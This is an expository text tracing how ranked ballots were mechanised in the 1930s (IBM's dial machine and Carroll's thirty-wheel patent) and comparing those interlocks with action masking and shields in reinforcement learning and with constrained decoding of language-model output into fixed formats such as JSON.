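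Some ranked ballots were simple enough for lever machines. Joseph Harris wrote in his Brookings Institution chapter that the machines Milwaukee gave up in about 1912 could have handled Wisconsin's preferential ballot if it were the only ballot on them. But the state's attorney general ruled that a city could use machines only if the whole ballot fit on them.

Milwaukee stopped using voting machines because of the preferential ballot, but it did not go back to them when Wisconsin repealed that ballot. The county election board refused to allow machines in county and state elections, and the city's board thought that using them only for city offices would confuse voters. After the law changed in 1928 and 1929 to let the city use machines in all elections, it tried them several times and decided against them. Other Wisconsin cities had similar histories. Harris doubted that legal difficulties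 fully explained why the machines were not used, since a public that liked them would have had the law changed.

Opponents of voting machines and opponents of proportional representation both complained that the two were incompatible. Harris didn't take either argument very seriously. A city could use paper for the ranked contest and machines for everything else, and only Cincinnati, Hamilton and Boulder were using proportional representation when he wrote. He judged it "not likely to spread so rapidly as to affect the problem."

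New York City adopted proportional representation in November 1936, two years after his chapter appeared. *Proportional Representation In New York City*, a history by Docter and Landsman for the electoral reform group FairVote, puts the vote at roughly 920,000 to 550,000. None of the city's lever machines could handle the new council ballot.

### The machine reported in July 1936

IBM had by then been working on the problem. An encyclopedia describes its first machine, summarizing an article by Hallett in the *National Municipal Review* of July 1936. Voters used a series of dials to record up to twenty preferences, one at a time, on a punched card. The machine prevented them from skipping a rank or giving two candidates the same rank. It allowed write-in votes, and a standard card-counting machine could tabulate the ballots at 400 a minute.

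The account leaves unclear how the machine blocked these mistakes, but voters entered their choices one at a time, so the machine may have assigned the ranks itself. If it recorded the first entry as the first choice and the next as the second, voters couldn't skip or repeat a rank because they never chose one. Roney's knob had prevented overvotes in the same way. Nothing in the account rules out entering the same candidate twice.

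At 400 a minute, one pass through Cincinnati's 124,091 ballots would take a little over five hours. In 1925 the city's election board was still ruling on doubtful ballots from the first count five days after the polls closed. Later rounds would also have gone faster, since officials would have to re-sort only the ballots that moved.

Hallett had a reason to present the machine favorably. His article came out four months before New York's vote, and he was a leading advocate of a yes vote. A working machine would have removed one of the opponents' arguments. His report is good evidence that IBM had something to demonstrate, but weaker evidence that the machine would have worked reliably through a long day of voting.

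### Carroll's thirty wheels

In July 1937 Fred Carroll of Binghamton, New York, applied for a patent on a ranking machine and assigned it to IBM. The Patent Office granted it in 1940, and it appears on Google Patents as *Voting machine*. Carroll mainly wanted to speed up the count by recording each voter's choices on a card or strip that sorting machines could read, so that clerks would not have to classify ballots by hand.

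The voter stepped into a curtained booth and faced thirty wheels behind thirty numbered windows. Each wheel had the names of all the candidates around its rim. To give a first choice, the voter turned a small gear until the preferred candidate's name appeared in window 1, then did the same at window 2 for the second choice, and so on. A voter with only five preferences set only five wheels. The wheels came in pairs on removable plates, so an election office could allow fewer choices by installing fewer plates.

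A fixed disc beside each wheel had one notch for each position, and a spring pressed a roller into one of the notches. This kept the wheel from stopping between two names, the equivalent of marking a paper ballot on the line between two boxes. Cincinnati had thrown out 18 ballots for such marks.

As on the later lever machines, the voter could change any choice until she opened the curtain to leave. Opening it started a motor that turned the main shaft once. Each wheel carried two cams (discs with stepped edges), one for the tens digit of the candidate's number and one for the units digit. A feeler, a small pivoted arm, moved toward each cam until it touched a step. The step determined how far the feeler moved, and a cable passed this movement on to a sliding punch over the ballot. When all sixty punches were in place, a bar came down and drove them through together.

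In Carroll's example, a voter set wheel 1 to candidate 14. One punch made a hole at 1 in the tens column for choice 1, and a second punch made a hole at 4 in the units column. An untouched wheel produced two zeros. The machine then reset the wheels to blank for the next voter.

The machine punched the ballot after the voter had left, so she never saw the holes. Judge Rogers's complaint that lever machines gave voters no evidence of what they had recorded also applied here. But the machine preserved each voter's choices together on a ballot that officials could recount.

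Each wheel could show only one name, so the wheels could not record two first choices. But the wheels were not linked to each other. They shared only the parts that read and reset them, and none of the patent's seven claims covers a link that would make one wheel's setting limit another's. A voter could set Jones on wheels 1, 2 and 3, or set wheels 1 and 3 and leave wheel 2 blank, and the machine would punch the choices as set.

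Carroll's machine took thirty choices in any order and did not block skipped ranks, whereas the one in the 1936 account took twenty, one after another, and blocked them. Carroll may have been developing the earlier design or starting afresh.

There seems to be no record of either machine being used in a public election. Docter and Landsman mention neither in their account of New York's council elections. The city repealed its preferential voting system in 1947, after ten years, and IBM lost by far its largest potential buyer.

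### 512 patterns, 64 settings, 16 rankings

A contest with three candidates and three ranks is small enough to count completely. On a paper grid with a box for every candidate at every rank, there are nine boxes, each marked or blank, and so 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns. Three of Carroll's wheels, each showing one of three names or nothing, have 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 settings. The valid rankings number 16: one blank ballot, three that name a single candidate, six that name two in order and six that name all three. For $n$ candidates and $n$ ranks, the three totals are

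$$2^{n^2}, \qquad (n+1)^n, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

The wheels shrink set A from 512 members to 64, while set V stays at 16. Of the 48 invalid settings that remain, 24 only repeat a candidate, 18 only skip a rank, and 6 do both.

A paper ballot with a box for a rank beside each of three names allows as many patterns as the wheels do. Each box can hold a 1, a 2, a 3 or nothing, which makes 64 patterns if voters write only those numerals. The wheels prevent a voter from giving two candidates the same rank, but they allow the voter to choose the same candidate for more than one rank.

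| Method of ranking three candidates | Possible patterns | Mistakes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Paper grid | 512 | Repeated rank, skipped rank, repeated candidate |
| Numbers beside names | 64 | Repeated rank, skipped rank |
| Carroll's wheels | 64 | Skipped rank, repeated candidate |
| One choice at a time, as reported in 1936 | 40 | Repeated candidate |
| One choice at a time, with each name usable once | 16 | None |

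The exchange is still worthwhile because it eliminates the mistake that officials can't repair. Officials can turn any of the 64 settings into one of the 16 valid rankings by reading the wheels in order and ignoring blanks and repeated names. This rule enlarges V to match A by changing the law instead of the machine. Cincinnati's law was stricter, and its board threw out 266 ballots because they had numbers but no 1.

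With thirty candidates and all thirty wheels, only about one setting in 760 billion is a valid ranking, but this figure is a poor guide to real errors because voters do not set the wheels at random. The reasons for rejection in Cincinnati are a better guide. Carroll's wheels would have prevented the 2,795 repeated first choices and the 219 ballots in the wrong ink or pencil. If nothing else had changed, the rejection rate would have fallen from 3.5% to about 1.1%, and most of the remaining rejections would have been blank ballots. But something else might well have changed, since New York's lever machines stopped overvotes and still lost more votes than paper ballots did.

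Some of the rescued ballots would also have recorded preferences the voter didn't have. A voter who wanted to put crosses by nine names might have set the nine wheels in the order the names came to mind. The first name would then have counted as strongly preferred to the ninth. With a paper ballot, the board could at least see that the voter had not ranked anyone.

Carroll could have prevented gaps by keeping each wheel locked at blank until the voter had set the one before it. A voter who wanted to remove her second choice would then have had to clear all the later ones first. Repeated names are harder to prevent. He could, for example, have given each candidate a wedge channel like the lever machine's, with room for one wedge and a connection to every wheel. The machine was meant to speed up the count, and this design would have added 1,170 wedges to it for 39 candidates and thirty wheels.

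### The write-in opening

A shelf below the wheels had an opening through which the voter could reach the strip of paper that would become her ballot. If a candidate she wanted to rank was not on the wheels, she wrote the name and rank on the strip by hand.

Carroll could not easily have left out the write-in opening, because the state laws that Harris reviewed uniformly required voting machines to let people vote for anyone, whether or not the name was on the ballot. But the opening had no connection to the wheels, and the feelers could not read handwriting. A voter could set wheel 1 to Jones and write "Smith, first choice" on the paper, repeating the first rank, the one mistake the wheels had made impossible. She could also write Smith in as fifth choice after setting only two wheels, or write in someone already selected on wheel 3. She might forget the rank, or write two names or something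 illegible.

Sylvanus Davis's slip holder had avoided this problem in 1894, because it operated the same interlock as his buttons. Carroll could have done something similar by adding a position marked "write-in" to each wheel. A voter who turned wheel 2 to that position would have set the rank mechanically and had only the name left to write.

Voters could still have written in any name. A machine can't list in advance everyone a voter might want, or determine whether "J. Smith" is the Smith on wheel 3, a different Smith or a joke. The sorting machine read only the holes, and the writing was on the back of the ballot, so officials would have had to turn over every ballot to find the ones a person needed to read.

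## Action masks and shields in reinforcement learning

Some AI systems also choose from a fixed list, as voters did on a lever machine. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy for choosing actions, making those that led to high rewards more likely. Many agents choose from a finite list of actions, much of which may be invalid at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, where one system had a list of 1,837,080 actions, including buying items the player could not yet afford.

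An action mask removes invalid actions from the list before the agent chooses. It is the closest thing in AI to the vote-for-one interlock.

### How a mask sets a probability to zero

The policy first computes a score for each action, as a language model does for each token. Ordinary program code then finds the actions that the rules forbid in the current state and sets their scores to minus infinity. Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the softmax gives these actions a probability of exactly zero, so the system samples only from the others.

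Suppose four actions have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 3, and the rules forbid the fourth.

| Action | Score | Probability | Score after masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.64 | −∞ | 0 |

Before masking, the four exponentials add up to about 31.2, of which the fourth action contributes 20.1. The mask removes that term and leaves a total of 11.1, so the other three probabilities grow but keep their proportions. The first action is still 2.7 times as likely as the second. The policy scored the forbidden action highest, but that score no longer affects which action is chosen.

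Many programs use a huge negative number instead of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón suggest −100,000,000, which leaves a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

Masks of this kind are now routine. *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (2026) describes a delivery-drone mask that assigns a score of minus infinity to any delivery that is beyond a drone's range or would miss its deadline.

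### Penalties for invalid actions

The main alternative to masking is to let the agent try invalid actions and subtract a penalty from its reward each time. This makes the actions less likely, as training does with a chatbot's harmful answers, but the agent can still choose them. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, points out that the best policy gives forbidden moves a probability of zero only as the penalty grows without limit.

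Penalties also make learning harder. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, while the reward for an allowed action is often noisy. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, call penalties "fundamentally flawed" for learning because a penalty combines these two signals into one number.

Huang and Ontañón compared the methods in µRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps. To give an order, the agent first had to pick a square containing one of its own units, and usually only two squares qualified. A random pick would be valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

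Some agents trained with a mask and others with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The scores are averages over four training runs.

| Map | Score with mask | Best score with any penalty | Score with mask removed after training | Invalid unit picks per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
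| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps of training, while the others took between 2,000 and 17,000. A harsh penalty made performance worse. On three of the four maps, agents that lost a whole point for each invalid action picked no invalid units by the end of training, but they harvested almost nothing.

The gap would probably have been smaller with more training, since these runs lasted only 500,000 steps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that ran for a billion steps on the survival game Craftax, where invalid actions did nothing. One type of agent scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one.

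Huang and Ontañón's mask was also incomplete. Each order had eight parts, including which unit should act and in which direction, and the mask covered only two. A masked agent could still tell a worker to harvest an empty square. In the ballot terms, the mask made set A much smaller but not equal to V.

### What an agent learns behind a mask

The last two columns of the table show how trained agents performed after Huang and Ontañón removed the mask. On the three larger maps, the agents picked an invalid unit on most turns. They still scored points because the game discarded the invalid orders and let them try again. The same mistakes would have worse consequences in a machine that carried out every order.

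Training with a mask does not teach the policy to avoid the actions the mask forbids. After a good result, the training algorithm raises the score of the action the agent took and lowers the scores of the other allowed actions. It leaves a masked action's score unchanged, because changing it would not have affected the agent's choice. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out the odd consequence that training penalizes a valid action that turns out badly more than an invalid one.

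Zabounidis and colleagues measured this directly in Craftax, where one of the 43 actions, "descend", is valid only when the player is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Agents trained behind a mask gave "descend" a probability of 30 to 50% in places where it was invalid. When the researchers withdrew the true mask, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The 30 to 50% figure is better evidence than the drop in score, which exaggerates the problem because the test relied on each agent's own predictions of which actions were valid, and these agents had never learned to make any.

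Agents trained without a mask had the opposite problem. "Descend" was useless almost everywhere, so training lowered its score. Because the agents used the same weights in every situation, the score also fell at the ladders, the few places where they needed to descend. The action's probability there dropped from 2.3% to below 0.01% within the first 50 million steps.

As a remedy, the researchers trained agents with a mask while also teaching them to predict which actions were valid. These agents scored 43.2 when they used their own predictions in place of the true mask. But the predictions were right only about 99% of the time, so a mask built from them is a fallible learned judgement rather than an interlock.

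Developers who rely on a mask have to keep it in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a safety filter need not reduce an agent's eventual performance, but the proof assumes the same filter stays in place afterwards. A trained refusal is part of the weights and is copied with them, but anyone who copies a masked agent's weights without the surrounding code gets a policy that may strongly favour the forbidden action.

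### A tank that must not overflow

A simple mask checks only whether an action is valid now, so it can allow an action that is harmless when taken but makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addressed such cases by introducing a shield, a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. A program derives the shield from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment.

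One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Two of them are

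$$G(\text{level} < 100), \qquad G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big)$$

where $G$ means "at every moment" and each $X$ means "one second later". The second formula requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

The model of the environment can be crude. In one example, it specifies that water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second. It omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the agent has to learn this but it doesn't affect safety.

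The rule and the model define a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which picks any flow rates the model allows. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. An algorithm solves the game by working backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The controller can stay safe forever from any unmarked state. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

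The tank's game has 602 states, but the main results are easy to check by hand. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is too high, because the level could reach 100. Similarly, 96 litres is too high with two seconds to go, and 94 is too high at the moment of opening. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A mask that checked only the next second would allow opening it at 97, and the agent would then have to break either the overflow rule or the valve rule.

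The lower limit works the same way. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or more. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent may open or close the valve freely, as long as it holds each setting for three seconds.

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by supplying a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The first kind is an action mask calculated by looking ahead. The second works with any agent, even one that has finished training. But Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still include unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

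They proved that no sequence of actions through the shield can break the rule, however badly the agent has learned, and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. In one of their tests, agents learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. Earning high rewards does not make an agent safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to cross a slippery cliff for a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

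### When the model is wrong

The proof applies only to environments that fit the model. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the controller wins the game, because it only has to succeed in the modelled world. Suppose a new pump delivers 3 litres per second. The shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could receive 9 more litres in three seconds and overflow, even though the proof is correct.

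*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the shield's behaviour in such situations undefined. Its driving-simulator experiments worked only with a cautious model that the researchers had adjusted by hand, an adjustment they would have to repeat for each application. A shield also needs accurate information about the current state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognizes an obstacle.

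Some shielding methods account for uncertainty in their guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's behaviour from samples and computes a shield for the worst case consistent with them, so the result is safe with high confidence but not certainty. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) allows for faulty perception, but its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and can weaken quickly as that number grows.

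These guarantees are much weaker than the one for the tank. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against giving the same "safety" label to guarantees proved under a model, guarantees that hold under limited disturbances, and results that researchers have only observed on hardware.

### Harm from permitted actions

A shield prevents only the harms that its rule covers. The three-second rule was meant to protect the valve. Suppose water enters at 2 litres per second while the valve is open and always leaves at 1 litre per second. The level then rises by 3 litres when the valve is open for three seconds and falls by 3 litres when it is closed for the next three. An agent could switch the valve 28,800 times a day without breaking the rule, and the valve would still wear out. The designers could add a daily limit, but only if they had thought of the problem.

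A shield that allows no risk can be too cautious to be useful. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which wind sometimes pushed a delivery drone off course. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around a building and earn a lower reward, while shields with a 3% or 5% risk limit let it fly between buildings.

The usual way to apply such a limit is to permit an action if the agent could still stay within the limit by being as careful as possible afterwards. The review gives an example in which the chance of disaster over four steps must not exceed 10%, and a certain risky action is acceptable only once. The shield permits the action at every step, because it calculates the risk each time as if the agent will take no more risks. An agent that takes the action every time therefore exceeds the limit, even though the shield approved each choice.

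Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no design can fully solve this problem. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. The chance of death must not exceed one half. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, so to guarantee safety it must block the fatal action in at least one room. It therefore interferes with an agent that would choose the fatal action only in that room, even though that agent's overall risk was acceptable.

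Designers therefore have to give up either the guarantee or some acceptable behaviour. Heck and colleagues built shields that keep the guarantee and block less than earlier safe designs, but the new shields may need large records of what the agent did and when.

### Scale and use

The best shields in the 2025 review handled environments with billions of states, far more than the tank's 602. This is still a tight limit, because only 33 yes-or-no facts about a situation produce 8.6 billion combinations. Designers can reduce the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the heater.

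Masks scale much better when the rules are quick to check, as in a game. In other fields, checking is the bottleneck. Reboul and colleagues mention building design, where checking whether a change meets the structural requirements may take lengthy simulations. They devised algorithms that learn the mask by trying actions. If each attempt reveals exactly how far an action is from being valid, the number of mistakes is at most the number of unknown quantities in the rule. Such mistakes are tolerable in a simulated building, but the algorithms can't learn a tank's limit this way if the tank must never overflow.

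Masking is standard practice in strategy games, robotic assembly and scheduling, according to Zabounidis and colleagues. Shields are less established. Researchers first tried them in computer games and have only recently applied them to robots and self-driving cars, in what the review calls "first steps". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many reinforcement learning papers labelled "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data. Companies that run reinforcement learning in production usually let it control one narrow part of a decision and leave the rest to the existing system.

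## Forcing a language model's output into a fixed format

A language model also chooses each token from a finite list, so a program can mask invalid tokens much as it masks an agent's invalid moves. Whether a token is valid depends on the text before it. A closing bracket belongs at the end of a record but not in the middle of a word, for example, so the program has to work out a new mask after every token. This method is called constrained decoding, and it is used to make the finished output fit a given grammar or schema.

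Developers mostly use constrained decoding to connect models to other software. A booking program, for example, needs the date and the airport in fixed places, so it can't act on a paragraph about flights. Developers usually use JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside curly brackets, with a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. They used to ask the model for JSON, check the result and try again if it was faulty. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* describes constrained decoding as "making invalid outputs impossible rather than merely detectable", which is close to Minsky's maxim about illegal states.

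### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen loan applications. The schema has one field, "decision", which can hold only "approve" or "deny". Ignoring optional spaces, the only valid outputs are `{"decision":"approve"}` and `{"decision":"deny"}`.

The program first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings. Here a valid output consists of `{"decision":"`, then one of the two words, then `"}`. The program then builds an automaton from the grammar, a network of states in which each character leads from one state to the next. This automaton has a single path for the opening characters, which splits into a branch for each word, and the branches rejoin for the closing characters.

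Since the model writes tokens and not single characters, the program traces each token through the automaton character by character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to a state where the output is complete and valid. The program gives a token a probability of zero unless tracing it ends in a live state.

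| Written so far | Some allowed tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `{"decision":"` | a, app, approve, d, deny | I, maybe, apple |
| `{"decision":"app` | r, rove | le, ly |
| `{"decision":"approve` | `"`, `"}` | d, s |
| `{"decision":"approve"}` | the token that ends the text | everything else |

The model's output can vary only at the fork. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.3 there and "deny" 0.1, with the other 0.6 spread over replies such as "I need more information". Masking removes those other replies and rescales the two remaining probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. In the terms used for ballots, the set of possible outputs A has shrunk to two texts, both in the valid set V.

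Checking every token against the automaton at every step is slow, since even GPT-2, an early model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes a program that goes through the vocabulary once, before generation starts, and lists the tokens that fit each state. At each step, the program then only has to look up the list for the current state. The paper's example uses decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model generates ".2", the mask also blocks "." and ".2", because a number can't have two decimal points. Willard and Louf released the method in an open-source library, Outlines.

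A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can't keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a system that instead uses a context-free grammar, which can handle such nesting. The announcement also directly compares training with a structural constraint. A version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on OpenAI's own test, and adding the mask raised this to 100%.

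### How much the engines enforce

That perfect score covered schemas that OpenAI's system accepted. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constraint engines, the programs that build and apply the masks, on nearly 10,000 schemas from real software. They recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how often the output was valid for those schemas. The table gives their results for about 1,700 schemas for calling software functions and 1,240 large ones, with 100 to 500 fields each, from the code-sharing site GitHub.

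| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Valid if accepted | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the open-source engines all ran with one small Llama model. Still, OpenAI's strategy was clearly selective, since it rejected 91% of the large schemas and enforced the rest without a failure.

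A failure in this table can mean different things. Outlines failed many cases because it exceeded the 40-second time limit, which is inconvenient but lets no invalid output through. It is more serious when an engine accepts a schema but enforces only part of it, like a voting machine whose custodian has set a vote-for-one contest to allow three votes. Geng and colleagues checked for this using an official test suite with 45 categories. XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in only one, but XGrammar failed to process schemas in only three categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. An engine that rejects a rule it can't enforce is safer, because the developer at least finds out that the rule isn't supported.

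These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a successor built for agents, which may need a different schema for each tool they call. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. A constraint can even save time, because an engine can fill in any characters the schema already determines without running the model. In the lender's schema, those are all the characters outside the two words. Guidance, which fills in characters this way, took 6.4 milliseconds per token on the function-call schemas, compared with 15.4 for the model alone.

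### Valid and wrong

Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, the model produced a rambling answer about 1895 and a place near Paris. With a mask that allowed only "19" and two more digits, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so the mask made the answer tidy but still wrong, and the error became harder to notice.

Chavan studied this gap with five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without a mask, four of the five produced some invalid output, and their success rates ranged from 79 to 93%. Both engines he tried, Outlines and XGrammar, raised every model's success rate to 100%. The mask also removed some content errors. Two models had copied prices from a receipt as text, in quotation marks or with a dollar sign, but got them all right once the mask allowed only numbers.

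Another task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model called the search but never the email, with or without a mask, because the schema accepted a list with only one call. A slightly larger model made both calls and got full marks from the automatic scoring, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." An email with no useful content can therefore pass a check of form. The exact rates mean little because there were only 14 tasks, so each one changed the validity rate by about seven percentage points.

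Larger models can make the same kind of mistake. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a database query can be grammatical but retrieve the wrong data, and that a well-formed JSON record can be false. The schema may also push a model to invent values. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns of this when the input is unrelated to the schema. If someone pastes a poem into a program that extracts calendar events, the output still needs a date. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, which is an instruction rather than a constraint.

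Forcing a model's output into a fixed format can hide a failure that a malformed answer would have revealed by causing an error. Carroll's ranking dials could have hidden a voter's confusion in the same way.

### How masking shifts the choice

A mask can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose a model's first token is *a* 90% of the time and *b* 10% of the time, and the schema allows only "aa" and "bb". Without the mask, the model would follow *a* with another *a* only 1% of the time, but would always follow *b* with another *b*.

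Both first tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask blocks neither, and the model starts with *a* 90% of the time. The mask then blocks everything except a second *a*, raising its probability from 1% to 100%, so the output is "aa" 90% of the time.

Now compare the probabilities that the model itself gives to the two strings:

$$P(aa) = 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009, \qquad P(bb) = 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

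The model assigns "bb" about eleven times the probability of "aa". If we keep only these two strings and scale their probabilities to add up to one, "aa" gets 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, yet masking makes it the usual output. As with the game actions, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not of whole strings.

For the lender, the model might write *a* as the start of "ask for last year's accounts". The mask allows the letter because "approve" also begins with it, and then forces the rest of the word. The lender receives an approval that the model would hardly ever have given without the mask. In practice "approve" may well be a single token, which would avoid this problem, but a long output with many fields has many places where a similar one could occur.

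In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five binary digits starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the grammar forced four more zeros.

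One exact remedy is to let the model write without a mask and discard invalid strings until it produces a valid one. In the toy example, 10.9% of attempts are valid, so this takes about nine tries on average. With a long schema that the model rarely satisfies by itself, it could take millions of tries.

The alternative is to weight each token by its prospects. Let $c$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given beginning, would end up with a valid string. The correct probability for the next token $w$ after the text $s$ is then

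$$Q(w \mid s) = \frac{P(w \mid s)\; c(sw)}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid s)\; c(sv)}$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after *a* and 1 after *b*, which again gives 8%. Ordinary masking amounts to setting $c$ to 1 whenever it is above zero.

Nobody can calculate $c$ exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from the samples it generates. It starts as ordinary masking, with $c$ at 1 for both tokens. If the first sample is "aa", the algorithm records that 99% of the probability after *a* lay on blocked tokens, and lowers $c$ for *a* to 0.01. The next sample then has only an 8% chance of starting with *a*. If the first sample is "bb", $c$ for *a* stays at 1, which is too high, until a sample starts with *a*. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the right values as samples accumulate.

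All that sampling makes ASAp slow. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. In the paper's tests, ASAp's results were also further from the model's own distribution, on average, than those of masking, presumably because it needed more samples than it got. The paper's alternative trains a small extra model on 1,000 free outputs for each grammar to predict $c$. This method takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking and cuts the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, though the prediction is approximate.

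None of this weakens the guarantee of form. Every method described here, corrected or not, outputs only "aa" or "bb".

### The dispute over reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Such a decline would give developers a reason to avoid strict formats, though these could help with classification, where the model picks from a set of labels.

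Will Kurt, whose company makes Outlines, disputed the evaluations in *Say What You Mean* and blamed the decline on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. His company had an interest in the answer, but Geng and colleagues later used his prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got results that supported him. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 80.1% alone and between 81.6% and 83.8% with the four open-source engines. Two other reasoning tasks showed gains of up to about three points, and no engine did worse than the model alone.

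Both camps measured the combined effect of two changes. A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also turns on the mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two by running the same prompts with and without masking. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Masking raised the share of well-formed answers from 56% to 92% without improving accuracy.

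Letting the model answer freely and convert its answer to the format in a second step recovered most of the loss. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in two. Three of the four commercial models showed little or no loss when they were only asked to use the format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did very badly when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. On mathematics problems in XML, another format with labelled parts, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had prepared it only for JSON.

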